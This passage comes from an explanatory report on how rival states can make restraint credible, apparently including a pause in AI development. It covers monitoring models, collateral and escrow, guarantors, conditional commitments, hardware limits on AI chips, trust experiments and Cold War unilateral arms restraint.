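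When rivals are more alike, the follower can catch up sooner. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader could do so in 4.4 months using only its own research. Deterring this follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. The agreement could never start at the original cost, but it could at half that cost.

If the rivals are equally capable, either would be ahead as soon as it secretly advanced, so no amount of monitoring could prevent that. An agreement can then work only if a small lead isn't decisive. If a breakout needs as much progress to succeed as a full-speed race makes in its first 12 months, the agreement can last until month 12.4, but if six months' worth is enough, the agreement can't start.

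An agreement can also gain time by making the pause more valuable. If the agreement requires the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, and this lowers the risk of catastrophe under the pause from 10 to 6.8 per cent, C rises to 2.6. That makes cheating less tempting and leaves more to spend on monitoring. The last workable date moves to month 25.5, if inspectors can check the safety research at little extra cost. This matters for proposals such as Plan A, in which the United States and China would pause for five years.

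### Assumptions behind the calculation

Gan chose illustrative values for the countries' payoffs and the cost of monitoring, and says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The lead, the catch-up time and the length of the race come from the AI Futures Project's scenario. Under a wide range of these numbers, the window shrinks because computing power grows, but month 18.9 is not a forecast of how long a treaty would last.

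The result also requires overtaking the paused leader to be decisive in itself. In the example, a follower that cheated throughout a 36-month pause would overtake the leader's frozen position, but the leader would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field, in month 39.6. The follower would therefore gain little from its breakout unless a temporary lead was useful before then, for instance as a means of coercion. The main example also keeps the window for answering a breakout by the leader fixed at 12 months. If that window shrinks as well, the agreement may end at month 12.4.

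Inspectors in this model never raise false alarms. If they raised one every ten years on average, and every alarm restarted the race, false alarms would end about 15 per cent of agreements before month 18.9. A real agreement would involve both the financial cost of monitoring and the security risk of letting a rival inspect data centres, but Gan leaves out the security risk, and Coe and Vaynman treat the financial cost as negligible. Gan also examines each review date separately and keeps C the same throughout. Governments that expected the agreement to collapse after month 18.9 might value it less at month 12, so it could fail earlier.

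Greater danger can make an agreement harder to sustain. The underlying scenario is harsher than the payoffs in the example, with an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe in a race and 2.3 per cent under a full 36-month pause. If governments believed those figures, the leader would at first rather be overtaken than restart the race (S would be above R), so its threat to restart would be empty and no amount of monitoring would deter the follower. Safety research during the pause makes a race less deadly, so the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. At the original monitoring cost, the agreement would work only from then until month 10.4.

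Racing by both countries remains an equilibrium at every date, even when the pause is workable. A country that expects its rival to cheat gets at most R by pausing, and less if inspectors don't detect the cheating in time. So it does better by cheating too, however much monitoring the two have already paid for.

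## Collateral, guarantors and conditional commitments

When inspectors may miss a breach or find it too late, a side that moves first needs some other protection. Its rival can hand over something it will lose if it cheats, or an outsider can promise to step in. The two sides can also bind themselves conditionally, so that neither has to move first. Each arrangement reduces the need to trust the rival but requires trust in somebody or something else.

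### Deposits that a cheater forfeits

Suppose an exploiter posts a deposit that it forfeits if it advances. Like a court's penalty, the deposit must be worth more than the 1 that the exploiter gains by cheating. A deposit of 1.2, for example, lowers T from 4 to 2.8, less than the 3 the exploiter gets by holding back. *Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub 2009) derives the general rule that the deposit must be worth more than T − C to the side that posts it, though it need not be worth anything to the other side. In one of Schelling's examples, a kidnapper wants to free a captive but fears that the captive will go to the police. The captive can give the kidnapper material for blackmail by confessing to a crime or committing one in front of him.

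The economist Oliver Williamson applied the idea to trade. His *Credible Commitments* (1983) distinguishes commitments that support an exchange from threats that one rival makes against another. *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985) shows that posting a hostage can benefit the side that posts it. In Williamson's model, a supplier makes a specialised investment before it knows whether the buyer will go through with an order. Suppose the investment costs $10, production costs another $30, and the product's value to the buyer is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. If the buyer can cancel for free, the supplier has to charge $50 to break even, and the buyer cancels half the time. If the buyer forfeits $10 to the supplier when it cancels, the price falls to $40 and the buyer completes 70 per cent of orders. The buyer's expected gain rises from $12.50 to $14.50.

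Mistakes about who has cheated mean that the deposit has to be larger. Suppose a judge confirms half of all breaches and wrongly finds a breach in 10 per cent of cases when the exploiter complied. If forfeiture is the only penalty, the deposit now has to be above 2.5. Raub shows that accidental forfeiture also limits how large a deposit anyone will post. Here the limit is 20, because above that the exploiter would do better with no agreement. If the judge confirms fewer than 15 per cent of breaches, the necessary deposit is above the limit, so no deposit works.

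The sides can put the deposit in *escrow*, where a third party holds it and releases it on agreed conditions. In an agreement with ten equal steps, cheating on any one of them gains an exploiter 0.1. If the escrow holder returns a tenth of the deposit after each step, only a tenth is left to protect the last step, so the original deposit must be above 1. If the holder keeps the whole deposit until the end, slightly more than 0.1 is enough to protect the last step, and therefore the earlier ones too. Escrow can also hold a reward, such as frozen funds that a state receives in instalments.

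A side's willingness to post a deposit does not show that it is trustworthy. If the deposit is above 1, an exploiter expects to comply and get it back, so it may post one as readily as a trustworthy side. In Raub's model, posting is a costly signal only if it costs an unreliable side more than a trustworthy one even if the deposit is returned, perhaps because it ties up money needed for a breakout.

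### Who holds the collateral

If the first mover receives the forfeited deposit of 1.2, being cheated leaves it with 1.2 instead of 0. That is more than the 1 it would get from mutual advance, so it can go first without trusting its rival. But it can also gain by inventing a breach. If its rival holds back and the first mover still collects the deposit, it gets 4.2 instead of 3.

The side holding a hostage may invent a breach as an excuse to keep it, a danger Williamson discusses as contrived cancellation. He advises a king who loves two daughters equally, and must send one as a hostage, to send the ugly one, because the other side will be less tempted to find an excuse for keeping her. Rivals could similarly agree that an escrow holder will destroy a forfeited deposit. That removes the reason to invent a breach, but a side that really was cheated would get no compensation.

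The holder may also keep the collateral without doing its part of the bargain. Weikert, in *The Princesses who might have been Hostages*, describes two daughters of King William of Scotland who went to England after the Treaty of Norham in 1209. Both were to marry sons of King John, but neither had by 1215. Their brother Alexander demanded the marriages in 1220, and a year later the elder sister married the English justiciar, Hubert de Burgh, instead of a prince. Weikert leaves open whether the sisters were hostages.

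Someone has to judge whether a breach occurred and keep the deposit out of both sides' reach. Companies can use an arbitrator who knows their trade, as Williamson suggests. An arbitrator between rival states would have to rely on the same weak inspections that made collateral necessary. It would also need to hold assets that neither state could seize.

Some collateral works without a judge to decide whether it should be forfeited. Raub's example is an employee who buys a house near a new job and bears the cost of moving again if he leaves. Chisik's specialised trading partners are in a similar position. But these losses occur only when the relationship ends, so they don't deter a breach that nobody notices.

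### Guarantors and mediators

A side may have nothing to pledge except the weapons it is supposed to give up, as is common at the end of a civil war. *Credible Power Sharing Agreements* describes a majority party that cooperates until an election and turns to repression once it controls the state's means of coercion. A minority that expects this may start a war first or try to secede.

The political scientist Barbara Walter, in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997), argued that civil wars are so hard to settle because the fighters must disarm. Fighters who hand over their weapons and territory can no longer defend themselves or punish a breach. She found that 55 per cent of wars between states from 1940 to 1990 ended at the bargaining table, compared with 20 per cent of civil wars. Talks in civil wars succeeded where an outside power guaranteed the settlement and usually failed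 where none did. Outsiders may prefer to guarantee settlements that already look likely to last, so the comparison may overstate the effect of their guarantees.

A guarantor can punish the side that cheats or protect the side that was cheated. A rival threatened with a penalty of 3 for cheating will comply if it sees at least a one-in-three chance that the guarantor will act. If the guarantor instead promises to restore a cheated first mover's payoff to 1, a first mover that thinks only 10 per cent of rivals like this one are trustworthy needs to be about 78 per cent sure that the guarantor will keep its promise.

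Intervening also burdens the guarantor, which may prefer to do nothing after a breach. Walter therefore looked for guarantors that had their own interest in the settlement and enough force to defend it. Two superpowers would struggle to find one, because hardly any outsider could seriously punish either of them.

A mediator who only passes on information does not need an army, but the sides must have a reason to believe the mediator. Andrew Kydd examines this problem in *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (2006). Under the payoffs used here, a side holds back only if it thinks there is at least a 50 per cent chance that its rival is trustworthy. Suppose its estimate is 40 per cent. If a mediator who judges trustworthiness correctly 80 per cent of the time, and reports honestly, vouches for the rival, the estimate rises to 73 per cent. It stays at 40 per cent if the mediator would vouch for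 anybody to get the two sides to disarm.

The mediator has a reason to be honest if it would rather see both sides advance than see one exploit the other. A mediator that favours one side may warn that side if the other plans to exploit it, but will vouch for the favoured side whatever that side intends, so it can help only the favoured side to trust the other.

### Promises that depend on each other

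Two rivals who each promise "I will stop if you stop" keep their word whether they both stop or both carry on. The promises therefore don't guarantee that either will stop, even though they seem to spare both sides from going first. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, point out that some conditional promises can't both be kept. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut any competitor by $50, no pair of prices fits both advertisements.

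One solution is to make each side's commitment depend on the other side's commitment instead of its action. For example, a divorcing couple face a prisoner's dilemma, and each can hire a tough or a flexible lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate if the other lawyer is also flexible and are aggressive otherwise. Each lawyer knows which type the other is.

With the exploiters' payoffs, a spouse with a flexible lawyer gets 3 against another flexible lawyer, 4 against a spouse who cooperates unconditionally, and 1 against anyone else. No other choice does better against any of these rivals. Even an exploiter can therefore hire a flexible lawyer before its rival acts, because the lawyer will cooperate only if the rival is bound too.

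The same approach works for any game in which two players each have a finite number of choices. Kalai and colleagues prove that suitable commitments can produce, in equilibrium, any feasible combination of expected payoffs that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. Repeated exchanges between patient players can support the same payoffs, but with commitments one round is enough, so there is no last-step problem.

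When one side has to give way, the commitments can include a lottery to decide which. Each side submits a sealed 1 or 2. One side gives way if the numbers match, and the other if they differ. Either side can ensure even odds by picking its number at random, whatever the other does. Unlike in Powell's lottery, the loser can't go back on the result, because both sides have bound themselves beforehand.

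These results don't rule out both sides advancing. If both spouses have tough lawyers, neither gains by switching alone. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the sides talk first and then sign a contract that takes effect only if both sign the same one. In a preliminary draft, *Commitment Design*, Xiong (2018) offers a proof that a suitable commitment procedure can always achieve an efficient outcome, meaning one where neither side can be made better off without hurting the other.

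All of this requires binding commitments. If a spouse can tell a flexible lawyer to turn aggressive at the last moment, an exploiter will do so and get a payoff of 4. Some heads of AI companies have said they would slow down if their rivals did, but nothing binds them to do so.

Each side must also be able to see the other's commitment. Suppose an exploiter can pass off a tough lawyer as a flexible one with probability f. Its expected payoff is then 1 + 3f, which exceeds the 3 it gets from a real commitment when f is above 2/3. Checking that catches more than a third of fakes is therefore enough to deter a calculating exploiter, but a side that is fooled gets 0. Kalai and colleagues leave open how much partly visible commitments can achieve, and note that earlier researchers disagreed about whether hiring an agent in secret changes anything. They also treat their commitment devices as mathematical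 constructions and ask who would supply real ones.

Rivals may also hide facts about themselves. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) extends the theorem to players with private information. Commitments can then achieve only outcomes in which no player gains by acting as if its private information were different. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* adds devices that disclose a player's information only on agreed conditions, and gives examples in which conditional disclosure makes an efficient outcome possible but unconditional disclosure does not. If anyone could build such devices, they might suit states that fear what inspectors would learn.

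### Treaties that wait for enough members

A minimum-participation clause applies the same idea to many states by letting a treaty take effect only when enough of them have joined. Suppose each of ten countries gets 3 if all hold back and 1 if all advance. If the treaty needs all ten, a country that signs early risks nothing while signatures are missing. If the treaty also binds its members, even countries that would exploit others' restraint will sign, because they get 3 if all ten sign and 1 otherwise.

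Requiring every country to sign before the commitment takes effect gives each one a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 named states and is not in force because several, including the United States, have not ratified it. A lower threshold avoids this but rewards staying out. If nine countries are enough, any country that can get a payoff of 4 by advancing while they hold back will wait for the other nine to sign, which brings back the war of attrition that the clause was meant to avoid.

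To take effect, the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases needed ratification by 55 countries, including industrialised ones that produced 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States declined to join, the protocol could not take effect without Russia, which gave Russia bargaining power until it ratified in 2004.

### Limits built into AI chips

Computer chips could, in principle, make a conditional commitment binding. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines a proposal to put a secure processor on advanced AI chips. Under one kind of agreement, the processor would only help states show each other what their chips were doing. Under another, it would block any computation that broke the agreed rules, and states could change those rules only if all or most of them signed the change.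 A state could still leave by making new chips without the processor, but its rivals would have time to react.

Aarne and Petrie compare the two with a simple model. In their main example, keeping the agreement is worth 3 to each side (C), winning a race is worth 4.5, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. A race has a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. If there is no catastrophe, the first side to defect wins with probability w, so its expected payoff from defecting (T) is 4.5 × 0.9 × w. The agreement is stable if T is below 3, so w must be below 74 per cent. The probabilities in the table are illustrative.

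| Chance that the first defector wins, barring catastrophe | Defector's payoff (T) | Other side's payoff (S) | Is defecting worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 2.2 | 1.8 | No |
| 74% | 3.0 | 1.1 | About equal to complying |
| 90% | 3.6 | 0.4 | Yes |

When compliance is only checked, the other side can use its own chips freely as soon as it detects a breach, so w should stay fairly close to 50 per cent. When the limits are built into the chips, defecting is harder, but a state that finds a way around them may gain much more, because its rival's chips are still restricted and removing the restrictions takes time. A software flaw could free a very large number of chips at once. The state that found it might also refuse to sign any change to the rules, which would keep its rival bound.

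Whether a state would look for such a flaw depends on what happens if the attempt fails. Suppose success would give it a 90 per cent chance of winning, while failure would expose it and start an even race worth 2.0 to each side. Trying is then worthwhile only if it succeeds more than about 60 per cent of the time. If nobody notices failed attempts and they take few resources, even a small chance of success makes trying worthwhile.

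Aarne and Petrie conclude that agreements based on checking would probably be more stable than those based on built-in limits, provided they dealt with the dangers that motivated them. They think built-in limits would have an advantage if a state could win a decisive lead within hours of breaking the rules, before its rival could respond, but they did not find this plausible in 2025. Checking also leaves both sides with powerful unrestricted chips, so a very fast race could start if the agreement collapsed, though the prospect of that race might deter both sides from defecting.

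The 74 per cent limit depends on assumptions about how much governments value each outcome. If winning is worth twice as much as the agreement instead of one and a half times, the limit falls to 56 per cent. A 33 per cent chance of catastrophe would raise it back to about 75 per cent. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably rather lose to human rivals than suffer a catastrophe. If losing is worth 0.9 instead of 0 in the main example, the limit falls to 68 per cent. A leader that already has an 80 per cent chance of winning would refuse the original terms, because racing is worth 3.24 to it, but the other side could offer concessions to make up the difference.

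To guard against hidden flaws, two rivals could each supply a security processor for every chip, and the chip would lock if the processors' outputs differed. A secret weakness in one processor would then not be enough to let anyone break the rules. Both rivals would still have to trust the sealed enclosure around the part that compares the outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each rival might build its own enclosure, one inside the other.

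## Laboratory and survey experiments

In laboratory tests of these models, players often did not trust each other when the models predicted they would, and sometimes did not cheat even when all their incentives favored it.

### Testing whether restraint proves good intentions

In Kydd's two-round model, a first step of the right size separates trustworthy sides from exploiters. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* reports an experiment in which 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, played a version of this model for money at a Purdue University laboratory. A computer paired them at random for each game, and each session had 24 to 43 games. Players knew their own type and the probability that their partner was trustworthy, which was 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3.

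In the second round, a trustworthy player earned $1 for mutual restraint, 67 cents for advancing alone, 33 cents if both players advanced and nothing for holding back alone. An exploiter instead earned 67 cents for mutual restraint and $1 for advancing alone. Stakes in the first round ranged from a fifth to twice those in the second. Between rounds, players could earn 50 cents by correctly guessing their partner's type.

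The results went in the predicted directions. Exploiters stopped showing restraint in the first round at lower stakes than trustworthy players did. Trustworthy players accounted for less than 60 per cent of first-round restraint at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 per cent at the highest. Players also correctly raised their trust more after seeing restraint that had put more at risk. Pairs of trustworthy players were most likely to end with mutual restraint when the first-round stakes were intermediate.

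Players cooperated far less than predicted. In 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, two trustworthy players were predicted always to hold back together in the second round. With all levels of trust combined, the highest rate was just over 40 per cent. With trust at 2/3, it peaked at 54 per cent. Individuals were less reluctant than this joint figure suggests, since two players who each independently held back about 73 per cent of the time would both do so in 54 per cent of cases. Even so, about half of these pairs ended in a conflict that neither player had reason to start, given their payoffs.

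Low trust hindered cooperation more than Kydd's conclusion implies. With trust at 1/3, first-round stakes of 0.8 or 1 times the second-round stakes should have distinguished trustworthy players from untrustworthy ones. Yet across first-round stakes from 0.4 to 1 times those of the second, pairs of trustworthy players failed to reach mutual restraint 60 to 80 per cent of the time.

Some of this caution cost players money. With trust at 2/3 and first-round stakes of 0.6, a trustworthy player could expect 91 cents from holding back at first and 65 cents from advancing. In conditions where holding back was the better choice, trustworthy players still advanced 43 per cent of the time. Those who advanced guessed their partner's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, against 79 per cent for those who held back. After seeing a partner hold back, players who had advanced raised their trust by 19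 points, while those who had held back raised theirs by 25.

Yoder and Haynes see this as a sign that some people assume the worst of a rival, though they accept that risk aversion may have contributed. It probably contributed a good deal, because a six-point gap in belief seems too small to explain so much advancing by itself.

### Programmed partners that make the first concession

Psychologists had tested conciliatory first moves much earlier, using Osgood's plan of announced unilateral steps. *Inducing Trust* (1968), by Marc Pilisuk and Paul Skolnick, used an extended prisoner's dilemma in which players could turn missiles into factories. Some faced a programmed partner that announced its moves honestly and disarmed a little further than they had. In the 1970s and 1980s, Svenn Lindskold and his colleagues ran experiments with programmed partners that followed Osgood's rules more fully.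 This approach generally drew more cooperation than the alternatives they tried.

These experiments show that people often reciprocate conciliation. They provide much less evidence about whether conciliation proves good intentions, because the experimenter had decided in advance that the partner would be sincere, so no exploiter could copy the announcements and small concessions and then cheat. Osgood's plan also combines announcements, generosity and persistence, so its overall success doesn't show which of these a government could leave out.

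### How large the first step should be

Andreoni and Samuelson (2006), in *Building rational cooperation*, isolated the effect of the first step's size. At the University of Wisconsin, 110 undergraduates each played 20 two-step games, never meeting the same partner twice. At each step, a player could either take a sum for themselves or give the other player three times as much. These are the exploiters' payoffs used so far. The total at stake in each game stayed the same, but the computer varied how much of it came in the first step. Players earned between about $7 and $24 for less than an hour.

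| Share of stakes in the first step | Players holding back in step one | Players holding back in step two | Points earned by the pair (20 if both always advance, 60 if both always hold back) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13% | Nothing at stake | 25.4 |
| 70% | 16% | 22% | 27.1 |
| 50% | 42% | 14% | 31.2 |
| 40% | 55% | 16% | 32.7 |
| 20% | 76% | 14% | 30.6 |
| 10% | 78% | 8% | 26.0 |
| None | Nothing at stake | 10% | 24.2 |

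Starting small worked better than putting everything into one step, and the best results came when the second step was one and a half to two times as large as the first. But when the first step was only 10 per cent, pairs earned hardly more than they did with a single step. Nearly four in five players held back at that small first step, and almost all of them then advanced at the larger second one.

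Even the best split worked mainly because players held back in the first step. About 70 per cent of the 12.7 points that pairs gained over constant mutual advance came from that step. In the games where both steps counted, both players held back in the first step 232 times, but both held back again in only 26 of those games. Pairs who held back together once therefore seldom did so again, at least when both players knew that the second step was the last.

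Players who choose the split themselves tend to start with a small step, and they gain more from it than players who are assigned the same split by an experimenter. Part of the benefit may come from making the choice, since proposing a cautious start could show that a player hopes to go further.

Small steps can also help groups cooperate. In a *public goods game*, each member decides how much to pay into a fund that benefits everyone, and each would rather let others pay. In *Incremental Commitment and Reciprocity in a Real-Time Public Goods Game* (Kurzban, McCabe and colleagues, 2001), players could add to their contributions bit by bit, so nobody had to get far ahead of the rest. In the first of two experiments, Kurzban and colleagues found evidence that letting players do this can raise contributions.

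Gradual steps also helped in a game closer to the assurance game, where a group benefits only if its members' combined contributions reach a required level. Groups whose requirement rose gradually coordinated better at the highest level than groups that started at that level or jumped to it after starting low. Members needed confidence that the others would contribute, and each success gave them some.

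The evidence is less clear when there are two players and one moves first. In *Incremental Approaches to Establishing Trust*, Kurzban, Rigdon and colleagues (2008) compared investments that could only grow with three alternatives: a single investment, investments that could only shrink, and investments with neither restriction. They described their results as mixed.

### When gradual steps do worse

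Results may be mixed because small steps waste time when the partner was trustworthy enough all along. Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021) tested this in *Building trust* with 684 students in Vienna and Konstanz, who earned about €33 each on average. A sender first chose how far to trust a receiver, who saw the choice and then either returned the trust or cheated. After each round there was a 3/4 chance of another, so nobody knew which round would be the last.

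In the basic version, the sender got 24 points for offering no trust. Offering full trust earned 56 points if the receiver returned it and nothing if the receiver cheated. Offering low trust earned 32 points or 20, which reduced both the reward and the risk. Some groups could choose among low, medium and high trust, while others could choose only between full trust and none. One receiver in eight was a computer that always returned trust, and the players knew this.

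The table shows how much the two sides gained together. Zero means the sender never offered trust, and 100 per cent means the sender always offered full trust and the other side always returned it.

| Version | Share of human receivers who must be reliable before full trust pays | Joint gain with gradual steps | Joint gain with all-or-nothing trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 4% | 33% | 46% |
| Larger loss from being cheated | 15% | 27% | 31% |
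| Smaller gain from cooperation | 24% | 38% | 38% |
| Smaller gain, and three receivers in eight are computers that always cheat | 42% | 13% | 1% |

Gradual steps did clearly better only in the last version, where full trust was so risky that few senders offered it. They did clearly worse in the basic version. Two-thirds of senders there started with low trust when they had that option, though most would otherwise have risked full trust, and their pairs missed the larger gains while the testing lasted. The differences in the two middle versions were too small to distinguish from chance.

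Receivers bore most of the loss in the basic version. In every version, senders gained at most 12 per cent of what full cooperation would have brought them. In the most dangerous version, senders lost an average of 1 per cent with gradual steps and 13 per cent without them. Small steps therefore did more to protect the side that goes first than to bring it profit.

Kartal and colleagues also observed that receivers tended to be more trustworthy when senders could offer only full trust or none, a result the theory had not predicted. Receivers may have felt less obliged to honour a cautious offer. If rivals react the same way, a very small first move could lead to worse behaviour than a bold one.

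### Known endings and accidental breaches

Researchers use the *centipede game* to study the last-step problem. Two players take turns, and on each turn a player either takes the larger of two piles of money, which ends the game, or passes, which doubles both piles. If both players reason backwards from the final move, the first player takes the larger pile immediately. In an experiment reported in 1992, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey had students at two Californian colleges play games of four or six moves, starting with piles of 40 and 10 cents, or four times as much in one version. The first player took the larger pile immediately in only 37 of 662 games.

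The last-step problem still appeared, but later than the theory predicts. Among players who reached the final move, between 69 and 85 per cent took the larger pile, depending on the version. McKelvey and Palfrey could explain much of the pattern by assuming that about one player in twenty always passes. Selfish players then have a reason to pass for a while too, because their partner may be someone who always passes.

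A first step towards restraint can therefore succeed even when both sides know when the exchange will end. But a known end does little to support steps that gradually get larger. Kartal and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which employers and workers interacted for a fixed number of periods. The successful relationships had high wages and high effort from the beginning, rather than building up to them gradually.

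Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber studied accidental breaches in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), using repeated prisoner's dilemmas with no fixed end. In the noisiest versions, a computer reversed one in eight intended choices. Players saw what their partner had done but not what the partner had intended. Where cooperation was rewarding enough, many players waited for two or three breaches before retaliating, and later went back to cooperating.

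Such patience avoids the cycle of retaliation described earlier, but it also lets an exploiter pass off an occasional breach as an accident. Patience was easier in the experiment than it would be between rivals, because both players saw the same record. Two governments with different intelligence reports may not agree that there was a breach.

### Who is persuaded by a concession

In the models, a costly signal is equally plain to everyone who sees it. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) questioned that assumption in *The Price of Peace*, with two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 deal in which Iran limited its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The signals pushed opinions further apart because the people most likely to change their minds were those who needed reassurance least.

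Under ordinary updating, a concession would usually raise a sceptic's trust more than a trusting observer's, because the sceptic's trust has more room to rise. Suppose a trustworthy government is four times as likely as an exploiter to make some concession. An observer who began with 20 per cent trust should move to 50 per cent, and one who began at 80 per cent should move only to 94. A sceptic who moves less than the trusting observer must think the concession less informative, perhaps because an exploiter would have made it too.

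This resembles the Purdue result, where the players who advanced also learned less from a partner's restraint. The people whose agreement a first mover most needs may therefore be the hardest to convince. Kertzer and colleagues conclude that signaling successfully requires knowing something about the recipient's outlook. However, the Iran deal was already a partisan issue in the United States, so some respondents may have been defending their political side more than judging Iran. An unfamiliar agreement might divide people less.

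### From students to governments

Yoder and Haynes argue that using students as subjects probably makes the test harder for the theory. If even inexperienced players respond to costly signals in the predicted direction, policymakers should too. The same argument weakens the finding that cooperation is rare, because officials who reason more carefully might cooperate more. An earlier study they cite found that students and military officers differed significantly in their choices and in how they handled uncertainty, though it used realistic policy scenarios rather than an abstract game.

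The direction of the effects in these experiments is more likely to hold for governments than the exact rates of cooperation. Governments, like the students in the experiments, plausibly learn more from a rival's sacrifice than from a gesture. But the experiments don't show that two trustworthy governments would fail to cooperate half the time.

The small stakes in these experiments are a harder problem. Tripling the value of a point made no significant difference in Andreoni and Samuelson's experiment. In the four-move centipede game, quadrupling the money raised the share of players who took the money at once from 7 to 15 per cent. Both changes in stakes are far smaller than the difference between losing a dollar and losing a war. The limited evidence suggests that people become more cautious as more is at stake. Andreoni and Samuelson's players cooperated in the second step 38 per cent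 of the time when it carried a tenth of the stakes and 8 per cent when it carried nine-tenths, though standard theory predicts no difference.

Students also play the same game dozens of times with new partners, while a government may face a given bargain only once. In the Wisconsin experiment, players held back in 34 per cent of all their choices but only 26 per cent in the last ten games, so they cooperated more in the early games. Those early games may be the better guide to a government's first attempt. The Purdue players, by contrast, hardly changed over time.

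The experiments also contradict the models. Players paid as trustworthy types cooperated much less than predicted, and players paid as exploiters cooperated more, even at the last step, when cheating could not hurt them later. Evidently some players disliked risk more than their payoffs implied, and some disliked cheating a partner who had cooperated. Real rivals are likely to vary in the same way, so a first move is riskier with a trustworthy rival than the models suggest, but more likely to be reciprocated by an apparent exploiter.

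The computer told every player at Purdue the probability that their partner was trustworthy, and many still acted as if it were lower. Government officials have to estimate that probability themselves, often with advisers who disagree about it, before they can judge whether a first move is worth the risk.

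## Unilateral arms restraint without inspection, 1955 to 1992

During the Cold War, American and Soviet leaders had to judge each other's intentions with far more at stake than the students in these experiments did. Several times, one government made a first move without a treaty or inspectors.

| First move | Response | How long the restraint lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet troop cuts in the 1950s | None from the United States | Until 1961 |
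| Soviet halt to nuclear tests, 1958 | American halt the same year | Until 1961 |
| American halt to atmospheric tests, 1963 | Soviet halt | A treaty made it permanent |
| American renunciation of biological weapons, 1969 | A convention, and a secret Soviet programme | The convention is still in force |
| Soviet halt to nuclear tests, 1985 | The United States kept testing | About 19 months |
| Soviet troop cuts, 1988 | Small NATO concessions, then larger ones | Larger withdrawals soon overtook the cuts |
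| American withdrawal of short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 | Soviet withdrawal, announced eight days later | No treaty ever made it binding |

### A rival that does not want an agreement

After Stalin died in 1953, his successors tried to reduce tension with the West. By May 1955 the two sides were close to agreeing on the main terms of a disarmament treaty, but the talks failed. In *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, Evangelista (1990) used declassified American documents to test whether two theories of cooperation, tit for tat and Osgood's GRIT, could explain the failure. In tit for tat, each side copies the other's last move. GRIT assumes that mistaken images of the enemy prevent cooperation. Evangelista found that neither theory explained the outcome, because the United States did not want an agreement at the time.

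Game theorists call it *deadlock* when a side prefers mutual advance to mutual restraint (R above C). Suppose its payoffs are the exploiter's with C and R swapped, so that mutual restraint is worth 1 and mutual advance 3. It will advance even if it is certain its rival will hold back. A threat to end the agreement won't deter it either, because it would be better off without one. Small steps and better inspection reduce the danger of being cheated, but this side would refuse to agree even without that danger.

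A rival can easily mistake deadlock for distrust, since a government may give the same public reasons for refusing in both cases. Evangelista could tell them apart only by reading internal papers. American officials did not fully release a June 1955 memorandum by the Secretary of Defense until July 1989. Evangelista's study covers a single negotiation, so it doesn't establish how common deadlock was.

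The Soviet Union also cut its forces without an agreement. According to Bunn and Holloway's *Arms Control without Treaties?* (1998), Nikita Khrushchev reduced them by more than two million men between 1953 and 1961. The Eisenhower administration called the cuts propaganda. It said that economic conditions had forced the Soviet Union to make them, and that they mattered little in an age of nuclear weapons.

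In a memorandum to the party leadership, Khrushchev (1959) proposed cutting another 1 to 1.5 million men from the Soviet armed forces even if no other country reciprocated. He argued that missiles would protect the country and that the economy would benefit, though he also hoped to reduce tension. A government with the same missiles that planned to exploit its rival's restraint might have made the same cut, so the cut was weak evidence of good intentions. Khrushchev weakened that evidence further by boasting about his missiles. In 1961, when Kennedy answered Soviet pressure on Berlin by calling up reserves, Khrushchev publicly abandoned the cuts he had announced the year before.

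### Halting nuclear tests

In March 1958 Khrushchev announced a halt to Soviet nuclear tests, but reserved the right to resume if the other nuclear powers did not stop. Eisenhower began a halt in November, on condition that the Soviet Union did not test. Each side could detect most explosions from outside the other's territory. Preparations for new tests were harder to detect, so either side could still surprise the other by resuming.

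The joint halt lasted almost three years. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, after sharp disagreements over Berlin, and cited French tests that had begun in 1960 as justification. The United States soon followed. Both governments had said the halt would help them negotiate a complete test ban, but those talks had broken down over mutual suspicion and on-site inspections.

Kennedy tried again in June 1963, calling for a relaxation of tensions in a speech at American University. He said that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as the Soviet Union did not. The pledge carried little risk because the United States could continue testing underground and could easily detect a large atmospheric explosion. American restraint began at once instead of waiting for the Soviet Union to stop.

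The Soviet Union paused its own tests, and Khrushchev accepted in principle a ban on all but underground tests, a major concession. The Soviet and American governments soon signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty. They later froze military budgets, cut actual or planned production of nuclear material, and withdrew some 20,000 Soviet and 14,000 American troops from the two Germanies. These steps ended after Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in October 1964 and the war in Vietnam escalated.

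In *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated these events as a trial of a strategy much like Osgood's. Bunn and Holloway agree that Kennedy's speech was meant to change how Soviet leaders saw the United States, but point out that its one specific military step was conditional. It is also hard to know how much Kennedy's gesture achieved, because he and Khrushchev had come close to nuclear war over Cuba eight months earlier and were already looking for ways to improve relations.

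### Renouncing biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American research on them to defence. Bidgood and Revill (2026) explain in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* that the United States gave up little. It had only a limited stock, and the National Security Council judged the weapons' value for retaliation "not great". The country still had its nuclear and chemical weapons. Nixon also faced criticism at home and abroad over the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

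The United States tried to show that it was keeping its word. It began destroying stocks and converting facilities in July 1971, with wide press coverage, and the Soviet health minister accepted an invitation to visit a converted site. A visit could show that one facility had changed its work, but it could not rule out other weapons facilities. The director of a Moscow research institute later said that the Soviet military would not have believed American assurances whatever the United States did.

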